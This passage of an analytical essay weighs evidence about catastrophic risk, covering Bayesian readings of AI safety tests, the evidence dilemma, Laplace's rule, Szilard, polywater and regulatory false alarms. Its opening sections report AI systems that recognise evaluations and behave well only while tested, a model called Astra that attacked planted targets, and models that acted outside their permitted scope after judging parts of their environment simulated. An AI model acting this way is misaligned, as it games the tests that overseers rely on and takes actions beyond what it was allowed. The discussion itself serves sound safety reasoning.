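| Risk before the test | 10% | 10% |
| Risk after a pass | 3.4% | 9.5% |
| Risk after a failure | 61% | 18% |

Yudkowsky and Soares in effect argue that good behaviour in tests is little evidence of safety for any system capable enough to matter. Someone who expects harmful goals to show up in minor work would give that behaviour more weight. Evaluation awareness makes a test less informative, because a dangerous system that recognises the test can behave well until it is over.

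Further tests may not help much, because a system that recognises one test will probably recognise similar ones. If a dangerous system had an independent 30% chance of passing each of three tests, passing all three would reduce the risk to about 0.35%. But if any dangerous system that passed the first test were certain to pass the other two, the risk would stay above 3%. Thousands of good results in one setting can therefore be less reassuring than a few in very different settings.

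A failure is more informative than a pass in both columns, partly because a safe system rarely fails in this example, while a dangerous one often passes. A failure would be less informative if safe systems failed more often. Astra often reasoned that AISI's environment might be simulated, and a system that attacks only targets it correctly recognises as fake could fail the test without being a threat to anyone. If safe systems failed half the time for this reason, a failure would raise the risk only to about 13% in the left-hand column.

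The possibility that a model was attacking only simulated targets is a weak excuse, because models make mistakes about what is simulated. AISI noted that in earlier incidents, models from another developer had said that parts of the environment were simulated and then acted outside their permitted scope.

These figures apply to the system that took the test. A successor's training may also have changed the relevant behaviour. If the chance of that is one in four, and people would then have to return to their original estimate of 10%, the 3.4% becomes about 5% for the successor. Failures also become less informative across generations, since developers try to correct them. Sol's high rate of attacks on planted targets was a poor predictor of Astra's behaviour on the same test, but researchers learned from it what to look for.

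### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment by about 100 experts chaired by Yoshua Bengio, describes the resulting problem for governments as an "evidence dilemma". If they act before there is much evidence of a risk, their measures may be unnecessary or ineffective. If they wait for stronger evidence, they may be unprepared when the risk arrives, or too late to reduce it.

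This resembles Collingridge's dilemma, but the difficulty comes more from the speed of change than from industries becoming entrenched. The report's example is students' use of AI to cheat, which went from negligible to widespread within about a year. Schools could recover from responding late, but a government that responded late to a system that had escaped human control could not.

Waiting also yields little evidence if dangerous systems usually pass the available tests, because another year of good results will barely change the estimate of risk. A government would learn more, without waiting for an accident, by funding tests that dangerous systems are less likely to pass. In the Bayesian example, good behaviour would be far more reassuring if a dangerous system had a 30% chance of passing the test rather than a 90% chance.

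The *International AI Safety Report* describes two arrangements that might ease the dilemma. In the first, people agree in advance on measures that new evidence of a risk will trigger. In the second, developers must provide evidence that a model is safe before they release it. The first arrangement uses failures, which are usually the stronger evidence, but it protects people only if the failures appear early enough. They appeared early enough with GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI found the problems in its own tests and could decline to release the model. The second arrangement does not depend on a failure appearing in time, but a developer could meet the requirement by passing many tests that a dangerous model would also have passed.

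## The record of past warnings

People judging a new warning can also look at how earlier ones turned out, as critics of restrictions on AI often do. Bailey (2023), in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, objects that doomsayers have a long record of being wrong. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, lists the population bomb, peak oil and other predicted catastrophes that never came. These critics argue that the alarm about AI is of the same kind, so it will probably come to nothing too.

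The entries on such lists need checking. CSIS includes a 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions of people, and answers that Covid-19 killed 7 million in three years. But 7 million is roughly the number of deaths countries reported. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the prediction was much closer than CSIS suggests.

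### How little a few cases establish

Even if every entry is correct, a short list is weak evidence. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for such cases in the eighteenth century. Suppose that every feared technology has the same unknown chance p of causing a catastrophe once people use it, and that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. The chance of n cases in a row without a catastrophe is (1 − p)ⁿ. Weighting each value of p by this chance and taking the average gives the estimate for the next case:

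∫p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫(1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The same assumptions also give an upper limit that p has a 95% chance of being below.

| Cases without a catastrophe | Estimate for the next case | 95% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 95% |
| 3 | 20% | 53% |
| 8 | 10% | 28% |
| 100 | 1% | 3% |

Many famous warnings can't be counted as true or false alarms yet, because nobody has done what people feared. Nobody has released a foraging replicator, made a mirror bacterium or deliberately cooled the planet. But people have exploded nuclear bombs, run colliders and done a huge amount of recombinant DNA research, which gives three cases and an estimate of 20%.

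Taking 20% as the risk from AI would be a mistake, because Laplace's rule uses only the tally and ignores everything else people know, such as the physics behind LA-602. The result also depends on the starting assumption. Someone who began at 1%, with as much confidence as 100 earlier cases would give, would still be at about 0.97% after three more.

A critic can get a much lower figure by counting more cases. In *The Doomers Were Right*, algon33 notes that the AI researcher Yann LeCun has compared fears about AI to old fears about coffee. Counting a hundred such false alarms would bring the estimate down to 1%. But people were already drinking coffee when others warned against it, and hardly anyone thought it would end civilisation. *The Technology Bucket Error* (2023) objects that technology is not one thing, so its good record in general is weak evidence about AI. But a narrower class,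 such as machines more capable than people, contains no cases, so the rule returns its starting estimate of 50%.

Freitas-Groff (2023) used many reference classes to estimate the risk that AI will cause human extinction by 2070. His estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he chose and combined the classes. He concluded that the concern does not rest on speculation alone, but that most of the classes do not support a probability of extinction above 50%. The range is so wide that any estimate of the risk must depend almost entirely on other evidence.

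### Szilard and the chain reaction

At least one early warning about a weapon that nobody could yet build was correct. In 1934 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard filed a patent in Britain on the nuclear chain reaction. According to AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks*, he described a chain carried by uncharged particles, the critical mass it would need, and its potential use in explosives. Nobody had yet discovered fission, the reaction that would make this work. Most other scientists took little interest for at least five years.

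Szilard wanted the patent kept secret. The British War Office turned him down, but the Admiralty accepted it in 1936, after he wrote that the process could lead to bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Grace noted that this was puzzling, because a patent usually makes an idea more public. The patent neither hid the idea nor interested the military in it, and her full study, which MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises, found it unclear which of the two he had intended.

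Leo Szilard's later efforts at secrecy worked better for a time. After the discovery of fission in late 1938, he and a few colleagues persuaded many physicists and journal editors to hold back sensitive results. The campaign largely ended when the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie insisted on publishing how many neutrons fission releases. MIRI says that Joliot-Curie's paper led several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes.

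Grace thought Szilard had probably slowed the German project somewhat, but that this may have made little difference because the project was far behind for other reasons. Later work on one of those reasons supports this view. German physicists gave up on graphite, which American reactors used to slow neutrons, and many people blame a mistaken measurement. An analysis summarised by EPJ Special Topics instead strongly links the project's failure to a lack of petroleum coke, the raw material for very pure graphite. If so, even a correct measurement might not have helped Germany much.

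Szilard was right about the hazard, and the precautions he took did little to prevent it. With s catastrophes in n cases, Laplace's rule gives an estimate of (s + 1)/(n + 2), so counting the atomic bomb as one catastrophe in four cases gives 33%. Someone who counts only human extinction would treat the bomb as a fourth safe case and get 17%.

Successes like Szilard's prediction seem to be rare. AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) scored about 20 efforts to head off a danger well in advance. Efforts scored higher when, for example, the threat was more novel and people got less feedback as they worked. None scored higher than Szilard's 7.24 out of 10. A researcher found the cases by searching the internet, asking friends and offering a reward for leads, and spent only half an hour on each, so the survey is weak evidence of how often early warnings succeed.

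### Polywater

In the early 1960s, the Soviet researcher Nikolai Fedyakin condensed water vapour in hair-thin glass tubes and found a liquid denser than water. Boris Deryagin, a prominent chemist in Moscow, took over the work. His team reported that the liquid froze at about −40°C and boiled at about 200°C, and he came to believe it was the most stable form of water. In June 1969, an American group published a spectrum that matched no known substance and proposed that the water molecules had linked into a polymer, which they called polywater (Distillations, *The Rise and Fall of Polywater*, 2020).

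If polywater was more stable than ordinary water, a little of it might convert any water it touched. That October, the physicist Frank Donahoe called it "the most dangerous material on earth" in a letter to *Nature*, and wanted people to treat it like a deadly virus until someone had shown it to be safe. Atlas Obscura's *Polywater, the Soviet Scientific Secret That Made the World Gulp* gives his reason, that once polywater got into the soil it would be "too late to do anything". He feared the Earth would end up like Venus. Ellis Lippincott, who had led the American group, thought the danger was slight, according to Time's *Unnatural Water*.

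Donahoe specified a mechanism and demanded a full reversal of the burden of proof. But a natural analogue counted against him. Water has been in contact with quartz sand for billions of years, so if polywater formed on quartz and then spread, the oceans should already have turned into it. Sceptics used similar reasoning to doubt that polywater existed.

Those who doubted that polywater existed were right. Denis Rousseau of Bell Labs reported in *Science* in January 1971 that the spectrum of sweat wrung from his shirt after a handball game matched that of polywater. Sweat is an unlikely explanation for the original experiments, according to London South Bank University, because some samples contained only silica dissolved from the tubes. Deryagin conceded in 1973 that impurities explained the results, and *Physics Today* reports that his group had found silicon or other impurities in even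 its cleanest samples.

Polywater does not fit Laplace's rule well, because people never used the thing they feared. It is evidence about how often scientists warn of something that cannot exist, not about how often a new thing does harm once it exists. The case also shows how quickly a false alarm can end when researchers can study the supposed hazard in tiny amounts. Less than two years passed between Donahoe's letter and the sweat experiment.

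### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

*Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) is the most systematic study of the record. It covers 88 cases in which someone had claimed that regulators acted against a risk that was not real. Most of the cases came from a few books and articles by critics of regulation.

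In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a regulatory false positive if regulators had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the activity did not pose it. They relied on reviews by international bodies where they could, then on national reviews, and otherwise on the scientific literature. They also list how they classed each case.

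| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk raised another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The four false positives were a warning label on saccharin, a mass vaccination against swine flu, the slow approval of food irradiation, and a decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false positives is misplaced.

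The list of 88 cases leaves out every precaution that nobody complained about, so four out of 88 is not an error rate for precaution. The verdicts are also open to dispute. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the study labels many highly uncertain risks as real, for instance by treating cautious regulatory assumptions as true values. The 32 undecided cases matter even more, because if all of them turned out to be harmless and regulators had acted on each, there would be 36 false positives instead of four.

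The table also shows that warnings can be wrong without leading to mistaken regulation. Large studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, and health agencies kept recommending the vaccine throughout. The case supports Bailey's complaint about alarmists more than a complaint about precaution.

Hansen and Tickner wrote for the second volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*, a study by the European Environment Agency. The first volume, from 2001, consisted entirely of false negatives, hazards such as asbestos that governments had been slow to act on. Its editors had asked industry for examples of unnecessary precaution and received none they considered suitable. That volume shows that ignoring warnings can do great harm, but not how often warnings are right, because the editors chose cases in which they were.

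### Why these cases transfer poorly

Nearly all of the 88 alleged hazards already existed, so the alarm usually began with an observation, such as bladder cancer in rats that ate saccharin. *From testing to estimation*, a study of cancer epidemiology, estimated that 3% to 10% of the findings it examined were potentially false positives. That rate is reassuring for findings based on exposed people, but warnings about unbuilt technologies are not based on such findings, so there is no reason to expect the same rate.

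Two of the four false positives, swine flu and the maize disease, were forecasts, which makes them the closest to hypothetical hazards. Officials expected both to return, and neither did the damage they feared. Two cases are too few to establish much, but they suggest forecasts may go wrong more often than measurements do.

Mistakes about existing substances are also easier to correct. Researchers could go on testing saccharin after regulators had required a label, and they eventually found that it causes cancer in rats by a process that does not seem to matter in people. A ban on building something can prevent such tests.

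### What the record leaves out

*Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI* argues that the base rate for human extinction is zero, so estimates of the threat from technology should start there. But nobody would be left to observe any other rate, which is also true of vacuum decay. People do survive smaller disasters, so the record of accidents that killed thousands is better evidence than the absence of extinctions.

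A precaution that works can make the warning behind it look unfounded. In the late 1970s, American regulators learned that nitrites in bacon could form chemicals that cause cancer. They limited the amount of nitrite and required an additive that blocks the reaction, and residual levels in cured meat eventually fell to a fifth of what they had been. Two critics later listed nitrites among the greatest unfounded health scares. In 1994, critics also dismissed the hole in the ozone layer as a scare, after governments had agreed to phase out the chemicals responsible.

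When a predicted disaster does not happen, preparation is not always the reason. Programmers repaired a great deal of software before 2000 to prevent failures when the date changed, and few serious failures followed. Measuring how much the repairs achieved would require comparing organisations that made them with similar ones that did not. No such comparison is possible for a single worldwide hazard.

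People remember both failed and correct warnings selectively. They enjoy retelling a failed prophecy, while a warning that proves correct, such as the one about asbestos, soon becomes ordinary knowledge and is no longer thought of as a prophecy. But many failed warnings are also forgotten, as CSIS says, and Szilard is famous because the bomb worked. Lists of past warnings seldom include failed hopes. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) cites Benjamin Franklin's hope, as he watched early balloons, that air power might convince rulers of the folly of war.

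### Wrong warnings and unlikely ones

A warning can be worth heeding even if it turns out to be false. Szilard recalled that early in 1939 he asked the physicist Isidor Rabi to tell Enrico Fermi that a chain reaction might be possible. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" When they asked him why, he said the possibility was remote, by which he meant about 10%. Rabi answered that 10% is not remote if it means that people may die of it. If a chain reaction had proved impossible, as Fermi thought 90% likely, Szilard would now be considered an alarmist, but delaying the publication of a few papers would still have been a reasonable precaution.

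If ten people each warn of an independent 10% danger, and all of them are right about the odds, there is still a 35% chance that none of the dangers materialises. It would take 44 such warnings to bring that chance below 1%. By contrast, Paul Ehrlich wrote in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. He presented this as certain, so a single decade was enough to prove him wrong.

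The warning that led the United States to vaccinate against swine flu in 1976 was reasonable. That January, 12 soldiers at an American base fell ill and one died, and the virus resembled the one that had killed tens of millions in 1918. Every earlier new strain of flu had caused a major epidemic. The vaccination programme and the lawsuits it led to cost about $225 million, while the 1957 and 1968 pandemics had cost the United States $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If the vaccine could have prevented all of such a loss, the programme was worth its cost as long as the chance of a pandemic was above roughly 3% to 6%. If it could have prevented only half, that threshold rises to roughly 6% to 12%.

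The grounds for concern were sound, but they were a stronger reason to stockpile the vaccine than to vaccinate people at once. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic, but the official in charge thought distribution would then take too long. British researchers had meanwhile given the virus to six volunteers, four of whom developed only minor symptoms.

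The Asilomar moratorium was probably another reasonable response to a danger that hardly existed. Such cases would be easier to judge fairly if people gave a probability and a date with their warnings. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, Lazar (2025) answers the charge that predictions about AI are predictably false by keeping to a clearly defined technological horizon. Warnings limited in this way can also form a record that others can score.

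### What precautions have cost

Researchers have measured the cost of only a few mistaken precautions, and those mostly concerned things that already existed.

| Precaution | Known cost |
|---|---|
| Swine flu vaccination, 1976 | About $225 million, and an increase in a rare nerve disease among the 40 million people vaccinated |
| No new American approvals of food irradiation, 1968 to 1983 | No full estimate, but irradiating 10% of poultry might have saved up to $50 million a year |
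| Recombinant DNA moratorium and guidelines | Two or three years of delay at most, by LeRoy Walters's estimate |
| Voluntary moratorium on H5N1 experiments, 2012 | One year of delay |

By mid-December 1976, American officials had received reports of 107 cases of the nerve disease Guillain-Barré syndrome, including six deaths. The disease was several times as common among vaccinated people as among others, and the government suspended the swine flu vaccination programme.

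Hansen and Tickner argue that the harm from false positives may be shorter-lived because people can catch over-regulation quickly. That was true of swine flu, but the pause in approving food irradiation lasted about 15 years. They also say the mistakes had useful side effects, including better disease surveillance and new sweeteners to compete with saccharin. These benefits are real, but spending the same money directly on surveillance would probably have improved it more.

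For the two moratoria, the table lists only the time lost, because nobody knows what the delayed research would have found or when. The harm from a delay also depends on what people can use in the meantime. Human insulin made by recombinant bacteria reached patients in 1982. If the guidelines delayed it by two years, most diabetics lost little, because they already had insulin from pigs and cattle. The same delay to the first treatment for a fatal disease would have led to deaths.
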